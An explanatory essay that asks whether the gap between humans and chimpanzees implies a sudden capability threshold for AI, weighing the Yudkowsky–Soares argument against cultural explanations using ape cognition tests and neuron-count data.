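# Does the gap between humans and other animals imply a major threshold ahead for AI?

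## The gap and the argument drawn from it

People debating the future of artificial intelligence (AI) often cite the gap between what humans and other animals have achieved. Humans have built cities, worked out the laws of motion and gone to the Moon, while chimpanzees have done none of these things, although the two lineages split only a few million years ago and the two species' brains have much the same parts. Some writers infer that intelligence has a threshold, a point past which a small improvement in a system produces a disproportionate gain in what it can do or bring about. They reason that evolution passed such a point somewhere on the way to humans, and that AI may still have one to pass. Others think that humans and animals solve problems in broadly the same ways, that language and culture made most of the difference, and that AI need not have such a threshold ahead.

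Whether a threshold lies ahead affects how much warning people would have before AI becomes much more capable. If one does, experience with today's systems may be a poor guide to systems that are only slightly better.

### How late the gap opened

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021) points to Tokyo, the Large Hadron Collider and the Bingham Canyon Mine, a vast open pit in Utah, to show how unusual humans are as a species. No other species deliberately controls its surroundings on anything like this scale. Chimpanzees pass some skills on to one another, but they do not remake the places they live in, and their survival now depends largely on what people decide.

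*Complete sequencing of ape genomes* (2025) puts the split between humans and chimpanzees at 5.5 to 6.3 million years ago, while *The complete sequence and comparative analysis of ape sex chromosomes* (2024) uses a figure of about 7 million. In both, gorillas branched off earlier, so chimpanzees are more closely related to humans than to gorillas.

The archaeological record shows very little change for most of the time since then. Stone tools appear about 2.5 million years ago. *The mystery of language evolution* (2014) describes later refinements as sporadic, with no sign of continual improvement until very recently. According to *The Minimalist Program and the Origin of Language* (2019), each innovation was followed by a standstill of hundreds of thousands of years or more. Brains grew during this time. People with modern skeletons were living in Africa a little under 200,000 years ago,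 but the earliest artifacts they left look thoroughly archaic.

Finds accumulate from about 100,000 years ago, starting with ochre mixed into pigment, followed by shells pierced for stringing and then, by about 80,000 years ago, engraved plaques at Blombos Cave in South Africa. Modern humans spread out of Africa around 70,000 years ago, and by about 40,000 years ago the Neanderthals and their other rivals in the Old World had disappeared. Researchers have long disagreed about whether modern behaviour developed gradually or suddenly. *Expanding the causal menu* (2024) recounts the long-held orthodoxy that it appeared suddenly in Europe about 50,000 years ago. The South African finds are much older than that. *Karl Pribram, the James Arthur Lectures, and What Makes Us Human* (2006), however, argues that symbolic thought was "a qualitative leap" with no gradual trend leading up to it.

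Most of what people picture when they think of the gap came later still. Farming began about 12,000 years ago, in a dozen places independently, according to *Homo sapiens, industrialisation and the environmental mismatch hypothesis* (2025). A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* dates the earliest known city to about 9,000 years ago and modern-style writing to perhaps 5,000. Science and industry belong to the last few centuries. On these dates, farming occupies roughly the last 6% of our species' existence and about 0.2% of the time since the split from chimpanzees. Bigger brains cannot explain the timing, because large brains were in place long before the first farms, and *Quantum Leaps in Human Biocultural Evolution and the Relationship to Cranial Capacity* (2023) reports a modest decrease in brain size late in modern human evolution.

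Another commenter under the LessWrong post quotes David Chapman's book *Better without AI*. Chapman writes that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years, and that the technologies that changed this apparently came from cultural evolution, not from any rise in innate intelligence. The second claim fits the dates well, but the first is too strong. Chimpanzees never left Africa, while people had settled much of the Old World tens of thousands of years before farming began.

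### The argument for a threshold

A current statement of the argument is *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, a page of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), the book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares contend that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Their answer to the question in the title is "Probably." Laid out in steps, the reasoning runs:

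1. The gap in outcomes between humans and chimpanzees is vast.
2. The biological difference between them is small.
3. So a small change in the design of a mind can yield a large gain in ability.
4. AI development may meet the same kind of change.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue from anatomy that the biological difference between humans and chimpanzees is small. Both species have a visual cortex, an amygdala and a hippocampus, and humans have no extra "engineering" module that would explain the Moon landings. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that there are some differences in wiring and that the human prefrontal cortex is more developed. They see size as the main difference. The human brain is three or four times larger, and it reached that size in small steps. In their view, more of the same hardware, slightly upgraded, was enough to produce a qualitative gap, much as a little more uranium can turn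 a nuclear reaction that dies out into one that runs away.

Genetics gives this claim mixed support. Human and chimpanzee chromosomes differ at about 1.4% of the positions where they align, according to *Evolutionary dynamics of pseudoautosomal region 1 in humans and great apes*. But *Complete sequencing of ape genomes* reports that, in comparisons among the apes, between 12.5% and 27.3% of a genome either fails to align or has no simple one-to-one match. Much of this is fast-changing or repetitive DNA, and some of it reflects the limits of alignment methods, so it does not measure how far the brains differ. It is still a reason to be wary of the familiar claim that the two species are nearly identical.

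For AI, "three or four times larger" certainly counts as small. In a note to the *If Anyone Builds It* supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that OpenAI's language models grew about a thousandfold in four years, from the 1.5 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) of GPT-2 to an unofficial estimate of 1.8 trillion for GPT-4. They mean that AI can quickly grow by a factor of three or four. The same figures can also support the other side. A thousandfold increase equals five or six successive increases as large as the chimpanzee-to-human increase in brain size, and although the models became far more useful along the way, none of those increases opened a gap like the one between chimpanzees and people.

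Yudkowsky and Soares do not know what took humans past the threshold. It may have been communication, the grasp of abstract concepts that made communication worth having, something nobody has thought of, or several abilities that each had to be good enough before the combination worked. They therefore cannot say how far AI is from a threshold of its own. Reaching one might take a model a few times larger, or it might take an entirely different architecture and a decade of research. They also concede that language and science may not act as thresholds for AI, because AI systems had some knowledge of both from the beginning. They suggest other thresholds for AI, such as gaining long-term memory, learning continuously, or becoming able to build better AI systems. They write that their wider case does not depend on a threshold, because steady improvement past human ability would be enough, and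 that the possibility of a threshold is mainly a reason to act early.

The inference in the third step is the weak part of the argument. Even if the gap in outcomes is vast and the difference in biology is small, the conclusion could be false if something other than biology produced most of the gap. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, hedges on this point. In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI with abilities as broad as a person's), it describes evolution as having produced a discontinuity "in returns, if not in intelligence itself". It doubts that humans owe their success to vastly superior individual intelligence, since vastly superior group intelligence, through innovations such as language, would also explain it.

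### The opposing position

The most compact statement of the opposing view is a comment by cfoster0 on Thane Ruthenis's forum post *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take on Alignment* (2023), which argued that a system either has general intelligence or lacks it. cfoster0 suggested that there may be "general purpose problem-solving strategies that humans and non-human animals alike ...", which explain the human lead when combined with "the unlocks that came from language/culture". On this view, the differences between people, animals and AI systems can be explained without a "general intelligence" peculiar to humans, so there is no reason to assume "any major threshold ahead of us corresponding to it".

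The shared strategies include trial and error and planning with a mental model of the world, both of which rats and crows use. cfoster0 argues that an animal's discoveries mostly stay with that animal because it has no language to pass them on. People can pool what they learn, hand it down, and build instruments and concepts on top of it. A cultural unlock is a gain of this kind, which comes from language, writing or another means of sharing knowledge and doesn't require better individual brains. cfoster0 adds that the accumulation was continuous, though it looks abrupt on an evolutionary timescale.

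The claim is only that one should not assume a threshold for AI that matches some special property of human minds. This is weaker than claiming that no such threshold exists. The comment also does not rule out a sudden change caused by AI systems that build better AI systems. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the human thresholds may not carry over to AI. The two sides therefore agree more about the facts than their tone suggests, and they disagree mostly about what to expect by default.

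Another participant raised a difficulty for the commenter's view. If the planning abilities of ordinary apes were enough for language, culture on the level of the early hominids should have appeared in many more species, but it has not. Some seed ability presumably started the cycle in which culture and genes drove each other's evolution. A third participant attributed the difference to human hands, which are so well suited to tools that intelligence benefited our ancestors in a way it could not benefit a dolphin or an elephant. Either suggestion would make the human line special without requiring a new and general kind of reasoning.

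### Three things people call a threshold

The word "threshold" can refer to a change in how a mind works, a jump in measured ability, or a jump in effects on the world. These don't have to happen together, but they are easy to confuse because they do in the popular picture of human evolution.

The transformer, the 2017 network design that underlies modern chatbots, changed how AI systems work. Yet Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge in a footnote that researchers can plot graphs on which it does not give a very large boost over competing designs. Its practical consequences were enormous, and Yudkowsky and Soares say these took until 2022 to mature.

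In 2007, the measured ability of chess programs jumped, but little else changed. The ratings of the best programs rose all at once by an amount that would earlier have taken a bit over five years. AI Impacts uses this jump as an example of a discontinuity, which it defines as a single advance that puts a measure of progress far above its earlier trend. It measures the size of a discontinuity in years of progress at the old rate. After the jump, chess programs still searched through possible moves much as before. A computer had already beaten the world champion ten years earlier, and hardly anyone outside computer chess noticed the 2007 advance.

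Farming, by contrast, changed the planet, and people took it up with the brains they already had. A new mental faculty is an unlikely cause because farming began separately in about a dozen places, and the same faculty would have had to appear in each of those populations at roughly the same time. The faculty could have existed long before farming, which also depended on climate, population or know-how. This is the best answer a defender of the threshold argument can give to the late dates: the mental change came early and its effects took a hundred thousand years to show. But anyone who gives that answer must also accept that crossing a mental threshold need not change the world quickly.

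The four-step argument begins with effects on the world, such as Moon landings, and ends with a prediction about the abilities of AI systems. It works only if the gap in effects is a fair measure of a gap between individual minds.

### One species, one scale

A separate worry is that the argument rests on a single case, the human one. People often state the argument as a rule that the smarter species ends up in control. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* tests this rule on other pairs of species. Chimpanzees are presumably cleverer than the leopards they live alongside, but they do not dominate them, and leopards fairly often kill chimpanzees. Carlsmith makes the same point with mice, whose fate chimpanzees never controlled. Across the animal kingdom, greater intelligence does not reliably bring control over less intelligent neighbours.

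This objection is a bigger problem for the simple rule than for the idea of a threshold. If cleverness brings no dominance among chimpanzees, leopards and mice but total dominance in humans, that looks like a threshold of some kind, at least in effects. The LessWrong post agrees, but denies that anyone can be confident of a second one. A single crossing shows that a threshold is possible, but not how many there are, how far apart they lie, or whether AI systems, which learn from the products of human culture, start out before or beyond the one that humans crossed.

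Talk of a small improvement in intelligence followed by a disproportionate gain seems to need a scale for measuring both. The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, deny that such a scale exists. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and there are a great many of both. One could list types of task, give each a weight and work out a score for every creature and machine, but different weights could be just as plausible and produce a very different ranking. Apes presumably have general intelligence too on this definition, and human intelligence is itself specialised, since people learn language easily but are poor at abstract logic. Chilson and Schwitzgebel see no sharp break between narrow and general intelligence, and they expect AI to go on combining superhuman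 strengths with odd failures, without ever resembling a person overall.

Carlsmith had already answered a version of this objection. He points out that houses also differ in many ways, yet a mansion can still be better to live in than a shack. By "more intelligent" he means only better at things such as planning, learning, communicating and remembering. This answer works when one party is ahead on nearly every relevant ability, as humans roughly are compared with chimpanzees. It helps less with an AI system that is far ahead of people in some respects and behind them in others, because a defender of the argument then has to say which abilities the threshold concerns. A defender can do that, and it improves the argument, because a claim about long-term memory or the ability to do AI research unaided can be checked, while "AI will cross the threshold of intelligence" is hard to test.

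### What each explanation of the gap would do to the argument

There are several rival accounts of why humans pulled ahead, and they bear on different steps.

Ruthenis holds that humans acquired a universal form of reasoning, an all-or-nothing ability to model and reason about anything, given enough time and memory. This is the account most favourable to the argument. If it is right, a small change in design did produce a change in kind, but the effects would not necessarily come fast. One reader who agreed with Ruthenis about the threshold remarked that humans are only barely over it and need years of education to become aeronautical engineers.

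Brain size is more ambiguous evidence for a threshold. It supports the claim that the human brain is a scaled-up chimpanzee brain, and its obvious counterpart in AI is computing power, which developers can add. But even if size explains the whole gap, there may be no threshold, because ability could rise in proportion to size. AI Impacts adds that if extra hardware brought disproportionately large gains, developers would be using enormous amounts of it well before they reached human-level systems, so they could not then make a large leap by cheaply adding more.

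If culture is the main cause of the gap, the inference from a small biological difference to a large gain in ability is weaker, because the gain also depended on thousands of years of accumulated knowledge. Part of the inference might survive, since a slight improvement in how well people learned from one another could have allowed knowledge to build up in the first place. That would be a true threshold, but in sharing knowledge rather than in reasoning. AI probably would not have to cross it again, because so much of human culture is already in the training data.

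The last step of the argument, from evolution to AI, depends on what evolution was selecting for. Evolution does not appear to have been selecting for the things humans are now so good at. If it began to favour them only late, their sudden arrival reflects that change and is only weak evidence about minds. AI Impacts infers that a process that aimed at human-like success from the start could probably have produced creatures with chimpanzee-sized brains that were like humans, only somewhat less capable. AI developers do aim at useful abilities from the start, so on this account those abilities should arrive gradually.

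The most basic question is still how much better one human mind is than one chimpanzee mind when neither can draw on a civilisation. If the difference is very large, the inference from biology to ability holds, whatever culture later added. If it is modest, most of the gap in outcomes must have another source. The everyday comparison doesn't settle this, because it is between an educated adult with a library and an ape in a forest. Carlsmith suspects that a single human without help or education would do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments.

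## How individual apes and humans compare in tests

Psychologists give apes and people the same problems to find out how much of the human advantage comes from individual minds. The best-known comparison used toddlers, who have had little time to absorb a culture.

### Toddlers, chimpanzees and orangutans

In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) gave the same 16 tasks to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The chimpanzees were 3 to 21 years old, and ten on average, and lived in sanctuaries in Uganda and the Republic of Congo. The orangutans were six on average and lived in a care centre in Indonesia. The children had been talking for about a year. Each participant spent three to five hours on the tasks over several days, usually facing a human experimenter across a table.

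The study tested two competing explanations. If humans simply have more general intelligence, children should outperform apes by about the same amount on every kind of task. The cultural intelligence hypothesis holds that humans differ from other apes mainly in their skills for learning from others, and that their other abilities grow from these skills. It predicts that at some early age, children do no better than apes on tasks involving objects but already do better on social tasks.

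Ten of the tasks concerned the physical world. Participants had to keep track of a reward while cups changed places, choose the larger of two amounts, work out from a rattle which cup held food, or pull in something out of reach with a stick. The other six were social, such as copying a demonstrated solution, finding food from a person's pointing, and telling from a failed attempt what someone was trying to do. The average scores, in per cent correct, were:

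| | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Physical tasks** | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Space | 71 | 71 | 60 |
| Quantities | 67 | 68 | 63 |
| Causality | 65 | 66 | 55 |
| **Social tasks** | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Social learning | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Communication | 72 | 57 | 55 |
| Theory of mind (reading others' aims and attention) | 65 | 40 | 36 |

Chimpanzees and children tied overall on the physical tasks, but each did better on some of them. Chimpanzees were far better at using the stick (74% against 23%) and better at tracking cups that changed places. Children did better on the three causality tasks that required a judgement before acting. For example, they used the sound of rattling food to find it 85% of the time, against 61% for chimpanzees.

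About two-thirds of the difference between children's and chimpanzees' social scores comes from a single task with three trials, which tested how readily each species copied a human demonstrator. The social score is an average of three scales, and this task makes up the entire social learning scale. Without it, the children's lead shrinks from 38 points to 20, which is still large.

Herrmann and colleagues concluded that the results strongly support the cultural intelligence hypothesis and give no support to the idea that humans just have more general intelligence. But they acknowledged that the distinctive human ability might be understanding unseen causes in general, including other people's intentions, because the children also led on those three causality tasks. That explanation would support the threshold argument more, since understanding unseen causes is much closer to general reasoning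 than a talent for copying is.

### Objections and repeat studies

An obvious objection is that a child of two and a half has most of its mental development still to come, while a ten-year-old chimpanzee does not. *Understanding Human Cognitive Uniqueness* (Laland and Seed, 2021) reports that genes for building connections in the prefrontal cortex are most active about five years after birth in humans, but within months in chimpanzees. So equal scores at these ages are no reason to expect equal scores between adults. But older children would have absorbed more of the culture that the study was trying to exclude, and these children had already absorbed some in a year of talking.

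A second complaint is that the apes had to deal with an experimenter of another species. Herrmann and colleagues replied that in earlier studies with the same social tasks, replacing a member of the animal's own species with a human made no significant difference. The children were also shyer than the apes, and boldness did not predict anyone's social score. This evidence answers the worry that the apes were nervous, but it is less convincing on whether the tasks favour a human style of communicating. Herrmann and colleagues expected more dispute about the social tasks than about the physical ones.

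The apes were also captive, though captivity may not have lowered their scores. Laland and Seed note that apes reared by humans do better on tests than apes with a more natural upbringing, and the sanctuary apes had grown up in close contact with people. Psychologists also have few apes to work with. *EVApeCognition* (Sánchez-Amaro, Ebel van Wijk and colleagues, 2026) pooled 18 years of research on great apes, which according to Neuroscience News comprised 150 publications on just over 80 individuals.

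The repeat studies raise a more serious doubt, about what the battery measures. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave it to 13 macaques and 5 baboons, which scored about as well as the apes on most scales. The chimpanzees' lead in causality came mainly from the stick task, which no monkey solved, and the macaques beat the chimpanzees on "theory of mind". Fichtel, Dinter and Kappeler (2020), in *The lemur baseline*, then tested three species of lemur. The lemurs did worse than monkeys and apes on physical tasks overall but matched them on social ones. Mouse lemurs, whose brains measure 1.6 cubic centimetres to a chimpanzee's 368, picked the larger of two amounts of food 66% of the time, the same as the chimpanzees. Results from birds are mixed. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*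 reports that ravens did about as well as great apes on both kinds of task, but *Recent developments in parrot cognition* reports that four parrot species often performed at chance.

Lemurs do as well as chimpanzees on this test, so it may be too blunt to rank them, as Schmitt and colleagues suspected. The social tasks, which came mostly from research on child development, may be so hard for nonhuman primates that all of them score near the bottom. The physical tasks may be so easy that good performers bunch together at the top. If so, the tie between toddlers and chimpanzees on physical tasks is weak evidence that they reason equally well. The evidence for a difference in copying looks stronger, because no lemur reproduced the demonstrated solution and, among the monkeys, only one baboon did, once.

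Social cognition may not be a single ability in apes. In a 2026 study described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Like Humans, Great Apes Think Differently From Each Other*, Manuel Bohn and colleagues gave six tasks to 48 great apes over a year and a half. Individual differences were mostly stable. Scores on most of the non-social tasks were correlated, but scores on the social tasks were not. Bohn said that nobody has yet built tests specifically for the minds of apes.

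### Strategies that people and animals share

The battery hardly tests the general-purpose strategies that cfoster0 thinks humans and other animals share. Experiments on single strategies test that claim better.

Trial and error is the most widespread of these strategies. In a matching task, an animal sees a sample shape and earns a reward for picking the same shape out of two. Nobody can explain the rule to the animal, so it guesses and gradually learns from the rewards. *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?* (Colombo and Scarf, 2020) describes a group of infant chimpanzees that took 816 trials to reach about 85% correct.

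The second half of that experiment showed that the chimpanzees had formed a new abstraction. The experimenters swapped in various items the chimpanzees had not seen before, and the animals still scored about 85% over the first 24 trials. They had learned something like "choose the one that matches", which applies to any shape. If they had memorised what to do for each shape, they would have had to start again with the new items.

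Animals also learn by watching, but they seem to learn different things from it than people do. When a demonstrator pointlessly taps a box before raking out a reward, humans copy the tap and chimpanzees don't. Laland and Seed suggest that copying everything benefits people because they have long depended on technology whose workings are hidden, whereas chimpanzees live among tools whose workings are easy to see.

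Wild chimpanzees do get help from their elders. Hernandez-Aguilar (2026), in *Savanna chimpanzee tool and fruit transfers facilitate the transmission of technological behaviours*, reports that camera traps in Senegal filmed 33 tool transfers, mostly between mothers and their young. With abandoned tools excluded, the receivers spent more of the next 30 seconds using tools than they had before the transfer, and the previous owners spent less. Hernandez-Aguilar counts this as a form of teaching.

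Planning with a mental model means working through possible actions before taking one. Western scrub-jays stored more food in a room where they had learned to expect no breakfast than in a room that usually had some. Apes passed up a small treat to keep a tool that would get them a better one later. In rats, cells that track the animal's position replay a route it has just taken through a maze and also go through alternative routes. Laland and Seed, who review all three experiments, add that nobody can tell whether the animals imagine the future as people do.

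A bonobo has since provided more direct evidence of thinking about what is not there. *Evidence for representation of pretend objects by Kanzi, a language trained bonobo*, by Bastos and Krupenye, tested whether Kanzi could follow a game of make-believe. An experimenter pretended to fill two empty cups from an empty pitcher, then pretended to pour one back. Orie (2026) reports in *Bonobos are capable of pretend play, just like human children* that 68% of the time, Kanzi pointed to the cup that still "held" juice. When offered a choice between real and pretend juice, he took the real juice in 14 of 18 trials, so he probably wasn't confusing the two. The psychologist Paul Harris cautions in Live Science's *Kanzi the bonobo could play pretend* that Kanzi followed other people's pretence, while two-year-olds routinely invent their own. Kanzi had also learned to communicate with symbols, so an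 untrained bonobo might do worse.

### Changing one's mind for good reasons

In *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs*, Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues (2025) tested whether chimpanzees at the Ngamba Island sanctuary in Uganda revise their beliefs in response to changes in the evidence, which philosophers have often thought only humans can do. The experimenters hid food in one of several containers, gave a clue and let the chimpanzee choose. They then gave a second clue that favoured another container and let the chimpanzee choose again. In the first experiment, according to the magazine Nautilus, the strong clue was seeing the food and the weak one was hearing it rattle. The chimpanzees tended to switch when the second clue was stronger than the first and to keep their first choice when it was weaker.

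An animal could do this by following whichever clue was more striking. *Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees (2026)* describes a further experiment that is harder to explain that way. Twenty-two chimpanzees chose a container because they had seen what looked like food through blurry glass or heard something rattle. The experimenter then revealed that the food was a picture of an apple stuck to a screen, or that the noise could have come from a stone. This removed the reason for the first choice without giving any evidence for the other container. The chimpanzees switched significantly more often than when the experimenter revealed something that left the original evidence intact, such as a clear screen or a leaf. In another experiment they took account of whether a competitor had seen evidence that they lacked, although that effect only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.043).

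Two-year-old children did not pass a different test of the same ability to weigh evidence. In *Nonverbal Rationality?*, Blakey, Rafetseder and colleagues (2025) showed 36 toddlers, 39 dogs and 21 pigs a reliable and an unreliable informant on two screens, and found that no group responded selectively when an informant became unreliable. The tests differ too much to show that chimpanzees reason better than toddlers, but it is hard to maintain that weighing evidence begins with human language.

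Apes did worse in other recent tests. *Contrasting two versions of the 4-cup 2-item disjunctive syllogism task* (2025) tested reasoning by exclusion. Four cups stand in two pairs, and each pair hides one piece of food. The experimenter shows what is in one cup, and the ape then chooses among the other three. A perfect reasoner would never switch to the other pair after seeing an empty cup, because its partner must hold food, and would always switch after seeing a cup with food. An ape choosing at random would switch about 66% of the time. An earlier group of chimpanzees had switched in 52% of trials with an empty cup and 85% of trials with food. The new group of great apes switched in 60% and 69%, barely different from guessing, and the chimpanzees among them did not show the pattern at all. In *Orangutans and chimpanzees show evidence of inferring* (2026), only one of 12 apes could at first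 work out whether a partly hidden breadstick was broken. A few more succeeded after small changes to the procedure, but by then they could have learned a trick that involved no inference.

Apes seem to reason well about some problems and poorly about others that look no harder to a person. Christopher Krupenye, who was not involved in the belief-revision study, told Scientific American that it points to some kind of reflection, but that it is unclear how an animal without language represents its beliefs. Schleihauf suggests that humans are special because we give reasons and ask one another for them. On that account, part of the human advantage again comes from how people interact rather than from individual ability.

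### Macphail's null hypothesis

In 1985 the psychologist Euan Macphail proposed that vertebrates other than humans do not differ in intelligence, either in kind or in degree. On this view, a fish, a pigeon and a chimpanzee learn by the same means and equally well, and language sets humans apart. Colleagues were unimpressed, and one called the hypothesis "the epitaph on the head stone of comparative cognition".

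It has held up better than that reception would suggest. Macphail explained apparent differences by arguing that animals often fail tests for reasons unrelated to intelligence, such as poor eyesight, clumsy limbs or a misleading task layout. The best example is pigeons, which for years seemed unable to learn the general rule that chimpanzees pick up in the matching task. Then experimenters trained the birds with three stimuli instead of two, and made them peck the sample 20 times before the choices appeared so that they treated the sample as separate from the choices. With both changes, the pigeons applied the rule to new stimuli as well as monkeys did.

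Colombo and Scarf conclude that Macphail was right that intelligence doesn't differ in kind among non-human vertebrates, but wrong that it doesn't differ in degree. Monkeys learn the matching rule with almost any training, while pigeons learn it only under the right conditions, and Colombo and Scarf regard this kind of difference as a difference in intelligence. Laland and Seed report further evidence against Macphail's hypothesis. Primate species that score higher on one laboratory test tend to score higher on others, and those that innovate more in the wild also tend to use tools and learn from each other more. If all these species were equally intelligent, this pattern would need another explanation.

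A more serious problem is that the hypothesis is almost impossible to refute. Someone can always blame a failure on a condition that the experimenters overlooked, and Macphail admitted that no complete list of such conditions exists. The hypothesis also treats humans differently from other animals. If a pigeon's failures are weak evidence about its intelligence, a chimpanzee's failures in comparisons with humans should be treated as weak evidence too.

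### No single human-only trait

Laland and Seed reviewed the abilities that researchers have proposed as uniquely human: mental time travel, tool use, problem solving, social understanding, communication and general-purpose thinking. They found that no single uniquely human trait explains the difference between humans and other animals. When someone claims that a trait is unique to humans, somebody usually finds it in another species. Even language, which no other animal has, consists of parts that are not uniquely human.

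General intelligence is one of the failed explanations for the gap between humans and other animals. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and a single statistical factor accounts for more than 40% of the variation in scores. Mice and rats show strong correlations of the same kind, as do primates in several studies. Laland and Seed found little evidence so far that human general-purpose thinking is vastly superior to that of other animals.

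Their own explanation is that humans are all-rounders whose abilities strengthen one another. Language helps a child understand what other people want, which in turn helps the child learn language. Both make it easier to learn about tools. Abilities strengthen one another in this way within a single childhood, over centuries of culture and over evolutionary time. This leaves the threshold question open. There need not have been any one missing ingredient, but abilities that strengthen one another can grow slowly for a long time and then quickly, much like the combination of "good enough" abilities that Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind.

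### The case for a broad human advantage

Other researchers think that individual humans reason better, and not only about people. Their best evidence comes from tasks that change how a problem looks but keep its logic the same. In the trap task, an animal must push food out of a tube or box without dropping it into a hole. Capuchin monkeys, apes, crows and children can all do this. When experimenters change what the trap does, most chimpanzees and crows fail to adjust, while preschool children usually succeed. Children of three or four, unlike apes, also prepare for more than one possible outcome. If a reward might drop from either of two exits, they put a hand under each.

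A famous result that once favoured chimpanzees has also been reversed. A highly trained young chimpanzee beat university students at remembering the positions of items, but students given the same amount of practice did substantially better than the chimpanzee. Laland and Seed, who describe these experiments, accept that humans may turn out to have an unusually powerful general-purpose ability. They point to the many differences between human and chimpanzee brains, and add that no other species consistently outperforms humans across several kinds of thinking.

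However, children are surprisingly bad at inventing tools without help. Until they are eight or nine, they do no better than other flexible tool users at tasks such as bending a wire into a hook, which a crow has also done. Adults often have a poor idea of how even simple tools work. On balance, the tests suggest that individual humans do reason better than individual apes, most clearly when causes are hidden or several possibilities are open at once. But the advantage the tests show is far smaller than the gap between what humans and apes have achieved.

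### What the tests can say about a threshold

The decisive experiment would compare adult chimpanzees with adult humans who had grown up without language, teaching or tools. Herrmann and colleagues predict that a child raised outside any culture would develop few distinctively human mental skills. Their whole account depends on that prediction, but nobody can run the experiment that would test it.

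Researchers have tried many times to give apes a human upbringing. Washoe, a chimpanzee, learned the meaning of over 300 signs. But the longest recorded utterance of Nim Chimpsky, another signing chimpanzee, was a 16-word jumble about wanting an orange, whereas two-year-old children already form varied grammatical sentences. Laland and Seed consider the differences that remain after such an upbringing strong evidence of a biological gap. Culture can't fully explain these differences, because it needs a learner who can absorb it. But a species could have gained that ability by becoming much better at copying and language, while each individual's reasoning improved only modestly.

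The animal experiments count against the simplest idea of a threshold, in which planning, abstraction or the weighing of evidence first appeared in humans. There could still be a threshold that depends on the degree of an ability or on a combination of abilities. Detecting either kind would require knowing how ability and achievement rose together across many intermediate minds, but the species that had those minds are extinct. Laland and Seed remark that our ancestors would have looked less exceptional while other human-like species were still alive. Tests can now compare only living apes and humans, whose scores would be the same whether the rise between them was steady or sudden.

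## What a larger brain buys

Brain size is the most obvious physical difference between humans and chimpanzees. If a modest increase in size turned an ape's mind into a human one, a modest increase in the size of AI models might do something similar.

### Counting neurons

A chimpanzee's brain weighs about 420 grams and a human's about 1,350 (Hofman, 2014, *Evolution of the human brain*). The human brain is thus about 3.2 times as heavy, near the low end of the usually quoted "three or four times". But weight alone can't explain the gap in intelligence between humans and other animals, since elephants and whales have much heavier brains than ours.

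Neuroscientists therefore count neurons, above all those in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer that people rely on for planning and language. In one method, researchers break up brain tissue in detergent until only loose cell nuclei remain, then count the nuclei in small samples of the liquid to estimate the total. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) used this method on an African elephant, which had three times as many neurons as a human, but 97.5% of them were in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, perhaps because of the demands of the trunk. *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale* (Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues, 2025) used it on half the brain of a single whale and doubled the result.

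*Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?* gives a whole-brain estimate for chimpanzees. The cortical figure below follows from Lancaster's (2024) review, *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution*, which puts the human number at roughly twice that of other great apes.

| | Brain weight (grams) | Neurons in whole brain (billions) | Neurons in cortex (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1,350 | 86 | 16 |
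| Chimpanzee | 420 | 28 | about 8 |
| African elephant | 4,619 | 257 | 5.6 |
| Minke whale | 2,684 | 57 | 3.2 |

These numbers are less certain than they look. Goriely (2024) argues in *Eighty-six billion and counting* that the human brain could have anywhere between 61 and 99 billion neurons. *The uniqueness of the human brain* lists three studies whose averages for the human cortex range from 10.2 to 21 billion neurons.

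The whale figures are the most disputed. Earlier researchers, who counted cells in thin slices of tissue, estimated that the minke whale has 12.8 billion cortical neurons, four times the new count. *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex* uses the same method and reports 37.2 billion for the long-finned pilot whale, more than twice the human number in the table. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues think the earlier teams sampled too little tissue. If the pilot whale figure is right, the number of cortical neurons cannot by itself explain why humans have science and whales do not.

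Herculano-Houzel and colleagues previously proposed that cognitive ability correlates with the total number of neurons in the cortex and cerebellum. They then found that elephants have about three times as many of these neurons as humans, and favoured the cortex alone. They may well be right, but a measure revised until humans come out on top is weaker evidence than one fixed in advance.

### An enlarged primate brain

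In most mammals, neurons become larger and more thinly spread as the cortex evolves to be larger. This mostly doesn't happen in primates, so a large primate brain holds far more neurons than a non-primate mammal's brain of the same weight. A gorilla's cortex and a giraffe's both weigh around 400 grams, but the gorilla's has about five times as many neurons, according to *Cellular scaling rules for the brain of Artiodactyla*.

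The human brain follows the primate pattern. In the table, chimpanzees and humans both have roughly 65 million neurons per gram of brain. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* concludes that our brain has the proportions expected of a primate and is remarkable only for its number of neurons.

Comparisons of brain tissue mostly support this. Lancaster reports that the human cortex has the same layers and mix of cell types as the cortex of other great apes, and that nobody has yet confirmed a type of neuron unique to humans. Even Broca's and Wernicke's areas, which people need for language, exist in other primates.

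Individual neurons did change, however. Human cortical neurons have longer and more branched dendrites (the fibres that receive signals) than those of chimpanzees. Many of the connections between neurons form on spines, which are small swellings on the dendrites. Lancaster also gives a fourfold increase in spines per neuron. With twice as many neurons, that would make about eight times as many spines in total. So the "small biological difference" in the threshold argument is a factor of two in cortical neurons, three in brain mass or eight in spines.

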